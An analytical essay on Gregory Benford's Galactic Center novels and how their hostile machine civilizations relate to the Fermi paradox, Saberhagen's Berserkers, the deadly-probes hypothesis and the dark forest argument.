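# Gregory Benford's Galactic Center saga and the Fermi paradox of machine civilizations

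## The silent galaxy and Saberhagen's Berserkers

In Gregory Benford's Galactic Center saga, a series of six science fiction novels, the galaxy seems empty because intelligent machines have outlived the species that built them. The machines suppress organic life, so young civilizations do not last long enough for anyone to notice them.

Scientists have argued for decades about why the galaxy seems empty. The Milky Way is roughly ten billion years old, and a civilization with spacecraft not much better than ours could apparently spread across it in a small fraction of that time. Yet nobody has found a signal, a visitor or an artifact from another civilization. This absence is called the Great Silence, and the conflict between it and the apparent ease of spreading is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

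### Hart's argument from absence

The paradox owes much of its modern form to one short paper. Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A: no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now. Some might have visited in the past, he allowed, but none of them stayed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If other intelligent species existed in our galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel.
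2. They would then have explored and colonized the galaxy, as humans explored and colonized the Earth.
3. They have had ample time to reach us.
4. They are not here.
5. Therefore they do not exist.

Hart admitted that Fact A might have other explanations, and he spent most of the paper trying to rule them out. One is that travel between the stars is too hard. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip to Sirius takes 88 years, but Hart thought a ship could carry several generations of travellers, or that the travellers might sleep, or live much longer than we do. He also thought a ship could carry enough fuel. A ship at that speed has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc², where M is its mass and c the speed of light. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 of the fuel's rest energy, and Hart assumed that a rocket could turn only a third of this into motion. On those figures, a ship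 must set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and then stop.

The calculation for which people remember Hart's paper tests whether aliens could be on their way but not here yet. He imagined a species that sends expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, whose colonies then send out their own, and so on. Without pauses between trips, the frontier moves outward at a tenth of light speed and crosses most of the galaxy in about 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage lasts before launching the next one, the time roughly doubles. Hart rounded up to two million years, about 1/5,000 of the galaxy's age of some 10 billion years. For lateness to explain Fact A, the galaxy would have had to go nearly all that time without a spacefaring species, then produce the first one less than two million years before humans, which Hart called a remarkable coincidence.

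The conclusion does not depend much on probes traveling at a tenth of light speed. The Pennsylvania State University astronomer Jason Wright has calculated that a wave of probes traveling at about the speed of the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star within two billion years, as the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams reported in 2026. At that pace the margin is still a factor of about five, down from a factor of thousands.

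### Why one exception is enough

Most proposed explanations concern what aliens want or do to themselves. Hart objected that any such explanation has to hold for every civilization at every stage of its history, because if it worked only 90 percent of the time, the exceptions would have filled the galaxy. One proposal is that advanced civilizations turn to spiritual contemplation and lose interest in space. This might explain why the inhabitants of a planet of Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but cultures change, and the Vegans of 599,000 BC might have felt differently. Even if the Vegans never changed, their habits would not explain why nobody came from Procyon or Altair. Hart made the same objection to nuclear self-destruction and to the zoo hypothesis, on which aliens have set the Earth aside as a wildlife preserve.

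A calculation, which is not Hart's, shows how strict this requirement is. If there are 10,000 civilizations, and each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of staying at home for good, the chance that all of them stay is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. The astronomer and novelist David Brin called the requirement the principle of non-exclusiveness.

If each civilization settles its own fate independently, a uniform outcome is very unlikely. But a single outside cause that acts on all of them can keep the whole galaxy quiet, even if ten thousand species don't share a temperament. Hostile machines would be such a cause if they could get everywhere. Hart hardly considered whether they could. His travellers were living colonists, and he mentioned robot crews only in passing, among the more speculative options.

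### Tipler's self-replicating probes

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler made the machines central to the argument. His paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* in 1980 and in Catalan translation as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981). *Physics Today* published a summary, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1981).

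Tipler's opponents, the astronomers who hoped to hear from other civilizations by radio, had to assume that an alien species knew at least as much as we do. Tipler started from the same assumption. He reasoned that such a species would also have rockets at least as good as ours, and would before long have computers good enough for a universal constructor, a machine that can make any device, including a copy of itself, if it has the materials and a program. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that such a machine is possible in theory. A spacecraft that carries one is called a self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe.

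The probe flies to a nearby star and stops. It mines the asteroids and comets that Tipler expected to find around practically every star, builds copies of itself and its rocket, and launches them toward the next stars, where they do the same. The species that built the first few probes pays only for those, which Tipler estimated would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo program.

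The wave's speed depends on the distance between stars, the speed of the probes and the time a probe needs to copy itself. Tipler assumed stars five light-years apart, probes travelling at a twentieth of light speed and 100 years for copying. Each step then takes 200 years, and the probes explore the galaxy in four million years. With the chemical rockets of his own day, at about 0.0003 of light speed, he calculated 300 million years, about three percent of the age of the galaxy.

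The reference work *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the idea of these probes to informal speculation by Calder in 1978 and Boyce in 1979, and describes the common attribution to Tipler as mistaken. The first proper engineering study was Robert Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980), a preliminary design with a generation time of about a thousand years. This is much slower than Tipler's fast case, but probes advancing five light-years every thousand years would still fill the galaxy in some 20 million years.

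*Physics Today* printed replies in March 1982 under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. Frank Drake, a leading advocate of radio searches, complained that Tipler was ready "to assume the possible to be the inevitable". Drake thought no society would spend so much on a project that might produce a result in 100,000 years. To produce results within a century, he argued, the probe would have to travel at about a tenth of light speed, which would take as much energy as the whole United States produced in 100 years. Tipler answered that a rocket driven by thermonuclear explosions would not draw on ordinary power stations, and that Drake had overestimated the cost by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Tipler seems to have had the stronger argument about fuel. Drake's doubt about motive is harder to dismiss, though Hart's objection applies to it, since a single extravagant civilization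 would be enough.

Another reply, dated May 1981, came from Benford. He too doubted that anyone would plan for a return after thousands of years. He also argued that self-reproducing machines "will mutate, just as life does", because no template copies itself perfectly and cosmic rays would keep altering the program. The machines might change their motivations or compete with their makers for raw materials in other solar systems, or one might come home deranged and try to destroy the biosphere of the planet that had launched it. A wise society, he argued, would foresee this and keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs (a parsec is a little over three light-years). The galaxy could then hold thousands of such regions with little overlap, and we might live in none of them.

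This only partly answers Tipler, because it needs every builder of such machines to be wise. If one is careless, everyone else will have to live with the malfunctions Benford listed. In the letter, he offered the danger as a reason why the probes might never come, and did not suggest that runaway machines had silenced anyone.

The astronomer Carl Sagan was Tipler's best-known opponent in the wider dispute. Sagan relied on the Copernican principle, that we should not think our place in the universe is special, and Tipler on Occam's razor, the preference for the explanation that assumes least. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Alex Ellery (2022) judges that the dispute faded without a clear winner.

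### Saberhagen's Berserkers

Science fiction had murderous machines roaming the galaxy well before any of this. The American writer Fred Saberhagen published his first Berserker story in the magazine *If* in January 1963 and continued the series until 2005. In the backstory, a species that later ages know only as the Builders made the Berserkers to exterminate an enemy, the Red Race. The machines destroyed the Red Race and then the Builders as well, either because the Builders had neglected to exempt themselves or because the exemption failed. Fleets of Berserkers then spread across the galaxy, still following the core of their program, an order to destroy all life.

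Saberhagen's first Berserker story, *Without a Thought* (1963), which *If* printed as "Fortress Ship", describes a machine nearly as large in cross section as New Jersey. It has pounded one colonized planet into a cloud of dust and steam, and only two small human ships stand between it and the next colonies. They dare not attack until a third arrives, which will take hours. The Berserker has a beam that stops any brain, human or electronic, from planning or predicting, without the victim noticing. To check whether the beam is working on a pilot named Del Murray, the machine proposes a simplified game of checkers by radio. If he starts to play like an idiot, it will attack.

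He prepares a couple of hundred small boxes. Each lid shows a board position with a colored arrow for every possible move, and each box holds beads in the same colors. The animal finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead without looking and makes the move of that color. After a lost game, it throws away the beads it used. This gradually removes bad moves from the boxes, and the animal begins to draw games instead of losing them. The Berserker cannot tell this from a learning mind, so it holds off until the third ship arrives and the humans destroy it.

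Neither player in this match understands anything. Saberhagen calls the machine's campaign an "unconscious war against life", and the humans in the story believe that the decay of radioactive atoms inside it selects its tactics, so nobody can predict them even in principle. It can talk, but there is nothing to negotiate, because the warlords who gave the command are long dead. A machine like this lacks the weakness Hart found in his contemplative Vegans. It has no culture that could drift, so after half a million years it would still be carrying out the same instruction. Once the machines begin to copy themselves, however, Benford's point about mutation applies, and the instruction could change.

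The Berserker of 1963 does not copy itself. It is ancient, and accumulated damage has left it weaker than it was a thousand years before. Berserkers gained the ability to reproduce as the series developed. In his memoir *The Berserker Story* (1977), Saberhagen mentions secret automated bases where the machines repair and improve themselves and build more of their kind, while explaining why his villains need never grow old and his series need never end.

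Nothing in Saberhagen's memoir suggests that he meant the Berserkers as an explanation of the Great Silence. By his own account, he was writing a puzzle story in the early summer of 1962, about a checkers computer that needs no hardware beyond boxes and beads, and was well into it when he realized that he had not yet thought about the menace his hero was to destroy. He typed the paragraph about the vast fortress off the top of his head. He later recognized that other writers had used automatic weapons that no one can turn off, and named a 1948 Theodore Sturgeon story as a probable example. His galaxy is also not silent, since he gave himself scores of planets with human colonies to work with, and "an occasional alien race if I need one". Later readers turned the Berserkers into an answer to the Fermi paradox. Brin did so in a 1983 survey of the controversy, and the proposal is now called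 the berserker hypothesis.

### Benford and the six novels

Benford, born in Mobile, Alabama, in 1941, was a working scientist when he took up the subject. He joined the University of California, Irvine, as an assistant professor of physics in 1971 and was professor of plasma physics and astrophysics there from 1979 to 2006, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Benford, Gregory*. His research included the center of the galaxy, where the later novels take place. The saga has six books. *In the Ocean of Night* came out in 1977 and *Across the Sea of Suns* in 1984. Benford revised the second book in 1987, the year he also published *Great Sky River*. *Tides of Light* followed in 1989, *Furious Gulf* in 1994 and the last book, *Sailing Bright Eternity*, in 1995. Some lists, including the one in Michael Grossberg's *Happy birthday, Gregory Benford* (2026), give 1996 for the last book, but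 the Encyclopedia records a London edition of 1995. The Encyclopedia also groups *The Stars in Shroud* (1978), a reworking of Benford's first novel, with the series, though it counts *In the Ocean of Night* as the formal beginning.

At least part of the saga predates Hart's paper. According to Author Wars, a novella titled "In the Ocean of Night" appeared in the May–June 1972 issue of *If*, the magazine that had launched the Berserkers. Other portions of the novel *In the Ocean of Night* came out in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* and in an anthology. The novella is weak evidence that Benford had his answer to the paradox by 1972, because the novel's copyright page, quoted by Author Wars, describes the magazine versions as "substantially different". The SF Encyclopedia dates the central theme, a struggle between organic and machine life that the machines appear to be winning,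 to *Across the Sea of Suns*, where it refers readers to its entry on Berserkers. That novel came out in 1984, three years after Benford wrote to *Physics Today* about machines that mutate and turn on their makers.

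## What the novels say, and what Benford says about them

*In the Ocean of Night* attributes the silence to the civilizations themselves. The British astronaut Nigel Walmsley flies out to meet the Snark, an alien probe that has entered the solar system and begun repeating human radio broadcasts. The Snark tells him that organic civilizations are unstable and that they flourish briefly and eventually destroy themselves, while the machines they built carry on and evolve. Walmsley calls the survivors "evolved adding machines", as Benford recalls in *Life At Galactic Center*, an essay about the series. The essay first appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in August 1995, according to the index of the magazine Locus.

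The Snark's account is a weak answer to the Fermi paradox, since Hart's objection to self-destruction as an explanation applies to it. The surviving machines also ought to be easier to notice than their makers, since they have had longer to travel. This is more or less true in the novel, where the solar system is full of evidence. The asteroid Icarus turns out to be an ancient spacecraft, and an armed alien wreck lies on the Moon. The wreck suggests an old war, but the Snark harms nobody and leaves when NASA fires a nuclear missile at it.

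### Hiding in the asteroid belt

Benford tried a different answer two years later in the short story *Dark Sanctuary*, which *Omni* published in May 1979. A laser beam hits Rosemary Jokopi, a prospector in the asteroid belt, and nearly kills her, but no second shot follows. She goes looking for the source and finds a rotating cylinder seven kilometers long, far too big for humans to have built in secret. A strange craft chases her but never fires.

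While she runs, she works out what she has seen. Travellers who had spent generations in a space habitat would no longer want to live on a planet, and they could get raw materials more easily from asteroids than by lifting them off the ground, so they would settle in the belt. The beam was a message from one habitat to another, and she had drifted into its path. A laser beam stays narrow over long distances, so nobody outside its path overhears. She concludes that other civilizations are silent for the same reason, and that they do not want younger societies to detect them. Then she tells the authorities on Ceres that she has nothing to report.

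In *Lightspeed* magazine's *Author Spotlight*, Benford said he had combined the Fermi question with O'Neill colonies, the large orbiting habitats that people were discussing in the 1970s. In *Science Fiction and the Probe* (Centauri Dreams, 2012), he instead named von Neumann's ideas about self-replicating probes as his starting point, although nothing in the story copies itself.

The story's answer holds up better than the Snark's, because a narrow beam has practical advantages for any civilization, whatever its temperament. But the answer would still fail if a single civilization preferred radio. It also differs completely from the novels' answers. The story and the 1981 letter, in which wise builders keep their machines close to home, suggest that Benford was trying out solutions without committing to any of them.

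### The Watchers

In *Across the Sea of Suns*, the machines do the killing. Radio telescopes on the Moon pick up a transmission from a planet of a nearby red dwarf, and the starship Lancer arrives there in 2061. The planet's inhabitants are primitive nomads who broadcast with organs in their bodies. The crew calls them EMs, after their electromagnetic waves. A satellite at least a million years old circles the planet, and it went into orbit at about the time meteors wrecked the surface. When humans try to get inside the satellite, it responds with lethal force.

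Walmsley and the ship's experts decipher the broadcast. The EMs once had an advanced civilization, which attracted the attention of machines that bombed the planet from orbit. The bombs flattened the cities, cracked the crust and permanently changed the environment. The survivors used genetic engineering to rebuild their bodies, with silicon and transistors in the nervous system. The satellite reacts to high technology but ignores anything that is part of a living body, so the EMs can transmit underneath it.

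Walmsley calls such a satellite a Watcher, an ancient armed machine that orbits a world and attacks advanced technology there. A machine that guards a world alone for a million years needs a fixed rule, and the EMs have found the loophole in the Watcher's rule. Because of their signal, the novel's galaxy is nearly but not completely silent.

The rest of the crew thinks Walmsley is speculating. They think the Watchers are weapons left over from wars in which organic species wiped themselves out, which is close to what the Snark said. At the next stop, the star Ross 128, a Watcher orbits a frozen moon much like Jupiter's Ganymede, where no technological species seems ever to have lived. The crew counts this against Walmsley, though a weapon left by a dead civilization would be just as hard to explain there.

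Walmsley reaches the moon and finds a reduced but intelligent people living in the ocean under the ice. They had links with the EMs before their Watcher came. In his 1988 *Reason* review, *Horror Stories for Bright People*, the novelist Larry Niven describes them as refugees from the EMs' planet. Ten kilometers of ice protect them from the Watcher, which keeps them from reaching the surface and developing technology. The moon looks dead to anyone passing by.

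Earth escaped because the armed wreck on the Moon had destroyed its Watcher long ago, so humans could develop radio and rockets unhindered. By the time the machines try again, humans have launched a starship. Alien ships drop two kinds of intelligent sea creature into the oceans, the Swarmers and the Skimmers. The Swarmers sink ships and later come ashore. Niven explains that the machines had kidnapped these creatures, who blame humanity. The crew of Lancer sees the invasion as an attempt to take a new world. On Earth the superpowers suspect one another and fight a full-scale nuclear war, as the machines intended. A machine fleet then sets out for the weakened planet.

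A later visitor to such a planet would find the ruins of a nuclear war and conclude that its people had killed themselves. The novel can therefore keep the Snark's observation that organic civilizations end in suicide, while casting doubt on how many did so without outside help.

It also answers Hart better than the first book did, because a single outside cause now acts on every civilization. But Hart's requirement that there be no exceptions now applies to the machines instead of the civilizations, because the machines must not miss any. If they guard 10,000 worlds and each Watcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down unnoticed, about ten worlds would be free to develop as Earth did. The machines need a second line of defense that arrives before an unguarded species leaves home, and in the novel it arrives too late.

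### The Mechs

In the ending Benford added when revising the second novel, Walmsley and his companions board the Watcher at Ross 128, find a map of places important to the machines and set off for the center of the galaxy. Benford told Jean Marie Ward in *Gregory Benford Interview* (2019), for *Buzzy Magazine*, that he had not really meant to write a series. The transition to the third book is noticeable because the machines change, and Niven called the first three books independent and quite different.

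*Great Sky River* takes place nearly 100,000 years after first contact, according to the synopsis at BingeBooks. The machines are now a civilization, the Mechs, and a few hundred humans survive on a planet called Snowglade. The Mechs have dried out its climate because they dislike wet worlds. Families named after chess pieces, such as the Bishops, live there as pests, moving in small bands and stealing to survive. They eat organic material meant for partly organic machines and adapt stolen equipment. Hunter machines sometimes kill humans by scanning their minds, but hunting them is a low priority, as Niven points out, and the Mech cities are busy raiding each other.

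Machines could cause the silence this way without planning to. A Watcher enforces a rule against technology, but the Mechs of Snowglade only need to want the planet for themselves. In Niven's summary of the series, the machines always win and life always rises again somewhere else, so the galaxy would usually have a few young civilizations, none of which lasts long.

The later books move toward the center of the galaxy, where, Killeen Bishop says in *Furious Gulf*, "Mechs have built plenty near True Center." Benford's essay explains why. A black hole sits at the exact center, and gas falling into it forms a hot disk. For the novels he sketched a food chain that lives on the disk's light. Photovores, thin sheets that hover above the disk, feed on the radiation. Metallovores eat the photovores for their metal, and parasites live on the metallovores. The "phase creatures" have given up solid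 bodies and become patterns in hot, electrically charged gas. The most intelligent machines stay farther out, where it is safer, and use the energy that the others collect.

Benford estimated that the black hole should swallow about a thousandth of a star's mass each year. If the disk turned a tenth of the rest energy of that matter into radiation, a common textbook assumption, it would shine like 1.5 billion suns. But he put the total output of the innermost fifteen light-years at only about ten million suns. He had noticed a similar mismatch in his own model of the jets that the disk should produce, and he first thought that the process might be much weaker than expected. Then he asked what would happen if something intercepted the flow, used it and turned it into "lukewarm heat". The novels take up this second possibility, with machines intercepting the energy. But the energy would still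 come out as infrared radiation, which telescopes can look for.

In 1984 the radio astronomer Mark Morris showed Benford a map of bright filaments at the galactic center, over a hundred light-years long and about one light-year wide. Benford first thought they looked artificial, but the model he published in the *Astrophysical Journal* in 1988 explains them by natural processes alone. Gas clouds crossing strong magnetic fields act as batteries, and the currents they drive light up the filaments. He later wrote that the model was "quite possibly completely wrong", and about life at the center he said only that nobody could rule it out.

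The last novel, *Sailing Bright Eternity*, gives the humans a way to win. The Kirkus review describes a secret in the Bishops' genes, infectious computer codes that will destroy the Mechs by subjecting them to intense pleasure. Three generations of the family each carry a piece of it. The book builds to a showdown between the Bishops and the Mantis, the Mech that has hunted them. This weapon is hard to reconcile with the food chain in the essay. For one code to kill them all, machines that had split into predators, parasites and clouds of plasma would need to have kept some very old component in common. That is possible, since all known life on Earth has kept nearly the same genetic code through billions of years of evolution.

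### Benford's reasons

Benford's simplest explanation, which he gave to Ward, is that intelligent machines dominate the galaxy of the novels "because they last longer", whereas we wear out. He also noted that stars began forming at the galactic center about ten billion years ago, more than five billion years before the Sun formed.

The arithmetic supports Benford. The number of civilizations that exist at one time is roughly the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last. If each organic civilization lasts 10,000 years and leaves behind machines that last ten million, machine civilizations will outnumber organic ones by a thousand to one, even if every machine is peaceful. Longevity can therefore explain why the machines are common, but not why they would attack anyone or keep quiet.

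The second reason is natural selection. Benford argues in the essay, as he had in 1981, that machines which reproduce will inevitably come under it. They would specialize to use local resources, and parasites, predators and prey would appear again. This makes the Mechs a more believable civilization but a weaker explanation of the silence. Selection favors machines that copy themselves successfully, and a machine that uses its energy to police distant planets may lose out to one that doesn't. The raids between Mech cities on Snowglade are what the theory predicts. But the Watchers were a good reply to Hart because they were a single cause of the silence, and competing Mechs are not.

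A third idea came from long conversations with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Benford reports that Minsky thought our concern with death and individuality comes from our biology, and that minds that never went through natural selection would not need it. If a mind can copy itself indefinitely, it has little reason to worry about one particular copy.

This fits badly with the second reason, since the machines in the essay go through natural selection. In Benford's sketches, the photovores panic when a predator comes near, and the most valuable machines run no risks. Perhaps both ideas can hold if selection acts on designs rather than individual machines. An ant colony does well even though its workers are expendable, and a line of machines might too.

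Outside the novels, Benford has been much less worried about machines. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted what he called the singularity: within thirty years humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and shortly afterwards the human era would end. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, compiled by the economist Robin Hanson in 1998, collected replies from thirteen people. Benford replied that a "resistive term" always gets in the way. In physics, a quantity that seems to be heading for infinity often stays finite once the equation includes friction, and he expected glitches, power failures and angry neighbors to have the same effect. He thought most of humanity would barely notice those who went ahead, who would still depend on the rest of us for physical power.

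Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, but he thought the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially need the people left behind. The saga fits his second point, since the Mechs have managed without their makers for a very long time.

In *Fear Not The AI*, Benford (2015) was still relaxed. He accepted that harmful software might mutate and evolve unnoticed, but he thought defensive software could evolve faster because humans would deliberately direct its selection. He also put his trust in suspicious inspectors and in human beings, who are "damned hard to kill". He thought that machines better than us at the highest levels of thought might never appear, and that the question could wait a decade or two, the first of which has now passed.

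The 2015 essay does not really contradict the novels. Directed selection works only while someone is there to direct it. In the saga, the makers have destroyed themselves, so natural selection shapes what their machines become.

### Mechs and Berserkers

The SF Encyclopedia's cross-reference to Berserkers suits the Watchers, which are fairly close relatives. It does not suit the Mechs.

| | Berserkers | Watchers | Mechs |
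|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Weapons that the Builders made for a war | Guards that a machine civilization put in orbit | Descendants of self-replicating machines whose makers died out |
| Aim | To destroy all life | To keep a world from developing technology | To survive and to gather energy and materials |
| Capacity to evolve | They improve and multiply, but keep the original order | None shown, with the same rule for a million years | They evolve by natural selection into many kinds |
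| What triggers an attack | Life | Advanced technology | Competition for a planet, theft, and later the codes in the Bishops' genes |

A Berserker that found the EMs would kill them, while a Watcher leaves them alone as long as they build nothing. The Mechs are harder to classify. Their publisher, Hachette UK, describes them on its *Sailing Bright Eternity* page as "dedicated to total annihilation", which would make them Berserkers. That description does not fit Snowglade, or Niven's remark that Mechs and organic beings form alliances and switch sides. It fits the last book better, where the Mechs have good reason to hunt the Bishops, who carry something that could kill every Mech.

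Unlike Berserkers, which need no motive beyond their orders, Benford's machines think for themselves and so need one. In *By the Light of That Ship in the Sky*, the critic James Nicoll (2017) lists "vague mysticism" about the divide between machines and life among the things he had forgotten about the first novel. He doesn't cite a passage, but he may mean the Snark's remark that machines cannot truly compete with organic beings, who live in "the universe of essences". That phrase doesn't identify any ability that machines lack, so it can't explain why they would fear or attack anyone.

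Nicoll also finds a clearer motive in the book. The machine cultures live long but hardly change, while intelligent animals die out quickly but are inventive enough to be a serious threat. This motive fits the Watchers well, because a species that gets from its first radio to its first starship in two centuries might soon overtake a culture that has stood still for a million years, and is easiest to stop early. The motive also explains why a Watcher reacts to technology rather than to life.

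If organic civilizations always destroy themselves, as the Snark says, the machines could wait for them to die out. One possible reason to act sooner is that a doomed species can still do a lot of damage in its last century. Benford's premises allow another reason, which seems stronger. Every civilization that dies leaves new machines behind, and these would compete with the old ones for energy and metal. Stopping the makers early would prevent these rivals from existing.

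None of this applies easily to the Mechs. They evolve, so they are not stagnant, and if Minsky was right, the fear of death should not drive them either. Their appetite for resources is enough to explain Snowglade, but not an attack on Earth, which is 25,000 light-years from the black hole, in what Benford calls a "boring neighborhood", and has little metal that a machine could not get more easily from asteroids. Benford still needs the Watchers to keep our part of the galaxy quiet, and some of the quarrelling Mechs would have to go on building and replacing them for millions of years.

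## Two arguments: deadly probes and the dark forest

Two arguments from outside the novels come close to Benford's answer. In the deadly probes argument, self-replicating machines kill every young civilization. In the dark forest argument, the killers are other civilizations, which all fear one another.

### Deadly probes

The Drake equation estimates how many civilizations the galaxy contains at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that lead to planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by the average lifetime of a technological civilization. In *The Great Silence*, Brin (1983) added other factors, such as how fast a species spreads and whether it avoids contact. He had trouble finding any factor small enough to explain the silence. Intelligence, for example, did not seem especially unlikely to him, because apes and dolphins had reached a similar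 level by separate routes.

The deadly probes scenario, or berserker hypothesis, gets around this difficulty:

1. A technological species can build self-replicating probes that spread across the galaxy.
2. Among many such species, at least one will release armed probes. Brin supposed that one in 10,000 might be paranoid or xenophobic.
3. The probes destroy every other civilization shortly after it discovers radio.
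4. Therefore the galaxy is silent, however often life and intelligence arise.

Brin concluded that the terms of the Drake equation need not be small. This is true of the terms for planets, life and intelligence, but the probes would shorten the average lifetime of a civilization. Brin's essay *Xenology* (1983), a popular version of the paper, lists the probes among the reasons a technological species might last only decades. The argument still answers Hart's objection because the lifetime is short for the same reason everywhere. According to Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, Brin thought that only one other hypothesis did as well at both answering this objection and fitting the observations.

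Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, describes two possible origins for the probes. Their makers may have been hostile, in which case they must have been among the first technological civilizations in the galaxy. Alternatively, a peaceful probe may have malfunctioned and passed the fault on to its copies. In the version Universe Today describes, the faulty probes begin by wiping out their own creators. Ćirković adds that the probes might home in on radio signals or sweep the galaxy without waiting for any.

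A copying error that makes probes deadly is easier to believe in than a deliberate plan to kill everyone, but it explains the silence less well. A hostile maker could at least try to design probes that check every copy against the original. Probes that became deadly through a copying error would go on making errors, so selection might favor descendants that stopped killing, as it might among the Mechs. The deadly probes would also have to defeat the probes without the error, which had a head start.

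Ćirković sees an advantage in a different cause, gamma-ray bursts. These extremely powerful cosmic explosions could set back life on many planets at once, and scientists better understand how that would work.

### The variant that Brin credits to Benford

*Xenology* first appeared in the magazine *Analog* in the 1980s, according to Brin's website, and the copyright line gives the year as 1983. The essay credits Benford with a version of the argument, which would date his version to 1983 or earlier. In Saberhagen's version, as Brin tells it, a civilization lets the machines loose by accident. In Benford's, a "particularly paranoid advanced species" wants no competition and fills the galaxy with self-replicating probes. When the probes detect new radio traffic, they home in on it with powerful bombs and "stop the infection before it spreads".

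*In the Ocean of Night*, whose alien visitor does no harm, was the only book of the saga in print before 1983. *Across the Sea of Suns* came out a year after the essay. Brin doesn't say where he found the variant. He may have heard it from Benford, with whom he later wrote the novel *Heart of the Comet*.

Brin's probes carry out the decision of a paranoid species, whereas the machines in Benford's novels have outlived their makers and act for themselves. Brin's probes would also have bombed the nomads of *Across the Sea of Suns* again for broadcasting, while Benford's Watcher ignores their signal.

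### Would anyone build them?

Sagan and the astronomer William Newman replied to Tipler in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, also published in 1983. They argued that a wise and cautious civilization would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out their home world or to escape every limit on their reproduction. The online post *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI* calls the second outcome a "technological cancer". Benford's 1981 letter makes nearly the same argument, except that his wise builders do make the machines but keep them close to home.

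The usual reply is that one exception is enough. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) traces this reply to Brin and extends it to other galaxies. With probes travelling at a tenth of light speed, one launch for every 100 quadrillion stars would have been enough to fill half the visible universe by now.

This is a good answer to Sagan and Newman. Their objection even supports Brin's argument, because if the probes are as dangerous as they feared, a careless civilization could silence the galaxy by accident.

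But the same reasoning applies to the friendly probes Brin considered in the same paper, which would seek out other species and help them. If a single civilization released these first, they might protect everyone else from the deadly probes. Anyone who argues from a single release therefore has to explain why the deadly probes won, and Brin's premises don't show that they would.

Like the Watchers, the killers must not miss anyone. There may also have been no victims. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) finds a substantial probability that we are alone, which would explain the silence without any killers.

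### The dark forest

If deadly probes exist, Brin noted, other civilizations may be careful not to leak radio waves. The dark forest hypothesis keeps the caution but doesn't need the probes. It takes its name from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, in which a character named Luo Ji works it out from two axioms and two further ideas:

1. Survival is the primary need of a civilization.
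2. Civilizations keep growing, but the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
3. Two civilizations cannot verify each other's intentions across interstellar distances. Even if both are peaceful, each may worry that the other is frightened enough to attack. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
4. A weak civilization may suddenly overtake a strong one, in less time than they need to exchange messages. Liu calls this the technological explosion.

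A civilization that finds another therefore can't safely wait, and should destroy it at once. Since others will reason the same way, it should also keep its own position secret. The universe is like a dark forest full of armed hunters, where the survivors keep quiet.

The hypothesis partly answers Hart, because although each civilization decides for itself, all face the same danger, and those that ignore it die. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) argues that evolution could select for inconspicuous civilizations in this way even if none consciously chose to hide. In a comment in The Kurzweil Library's *A Darwinian explanation for the Fermi paradox* (2011), Brin allowed that the explanation could be true but complained that it had been around "a boringly long time".

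A single loud civilization could still be a problem for the hypothesis. If it had already settled a thousand systems, one hunter could not silence it with one shot, and the rest of the galaxy would be able to see it in the meantime.

### When is it safer to strike first?

*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) rebuilds Liu's argument with game theory and checks the proofs by computer. Under the two axioms alone, civilizations that put survival first and compete for finite matter could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if somebody enforced treaties, or if defense were much easier than attack. Ou therefore adds conditions to rule these cases out, including Liu's own chain of suspicion and technological explosion.

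Hiding is the better choice if some civilizations are hostile, if broadcasting makes detection more likely, and if extinction is bad enough to outweigh any benefits contact might bring.

Striking first is harder to justify, because a failed strike reveals the attacker. Suppose any strike succeeds with probability q, and the other side will strike first with probability r. A civilization that waits dies with probability rq. A civilization that strikes dies only if its own strike fails and the return strike succeeds, which has probability (1 − q)q. If the resources used in a strike matter little next to extinction, striking is better only when r is greater than 1 − q. For example, if strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, a civilization should strike when the chance of being attacked is above 10 percent, but if they succeed only 30 percent of the time, that chance has to exceed 70 percent.

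Mutual fear therefore does not always escalate, contrary to the chain of suspicion. If civilizations are alike and the share of hostile ones is below 1 − q, the peaceful ones have no reason to shoot or to expect each other to. Peace can then last, but so can a state in which everyone shoots because they expect others to. Ou finds that when hostile civilizations are rare, shooting is the safer choice if strikes succeed more than about half the time. Liu's hunters can destroy a star, so their strikes easily exceed that rate, though perhaps not against a civilization with colonies around several stars.

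Ou's main result concerns two civilizations, but others may be watching. In *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), Harvey Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, examines sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and finds that ten assume a known set of players. Dam drops this assumption. An unseen civilization might attack whoever fires first, help whoever holds back, or destroy the target itself.

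In one of Dam's examples, a civilization knows that its neighbor will attack it at every step, and that each attack has a 99 percent chance of success. Its own strikes succeed 90 percent of the time. If nobody else is there, it can expect to survive for 2.63 of the next three steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. If there may be unseen parties and it knows nothing about what they would do, striking is certain to be better only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5 percent. When the civilization looks 200 steps ahead, that limit falls to 3.9 percent. It falls this far because unseen parties might help. If they never help anyone, the limit stays at about 47 percent.

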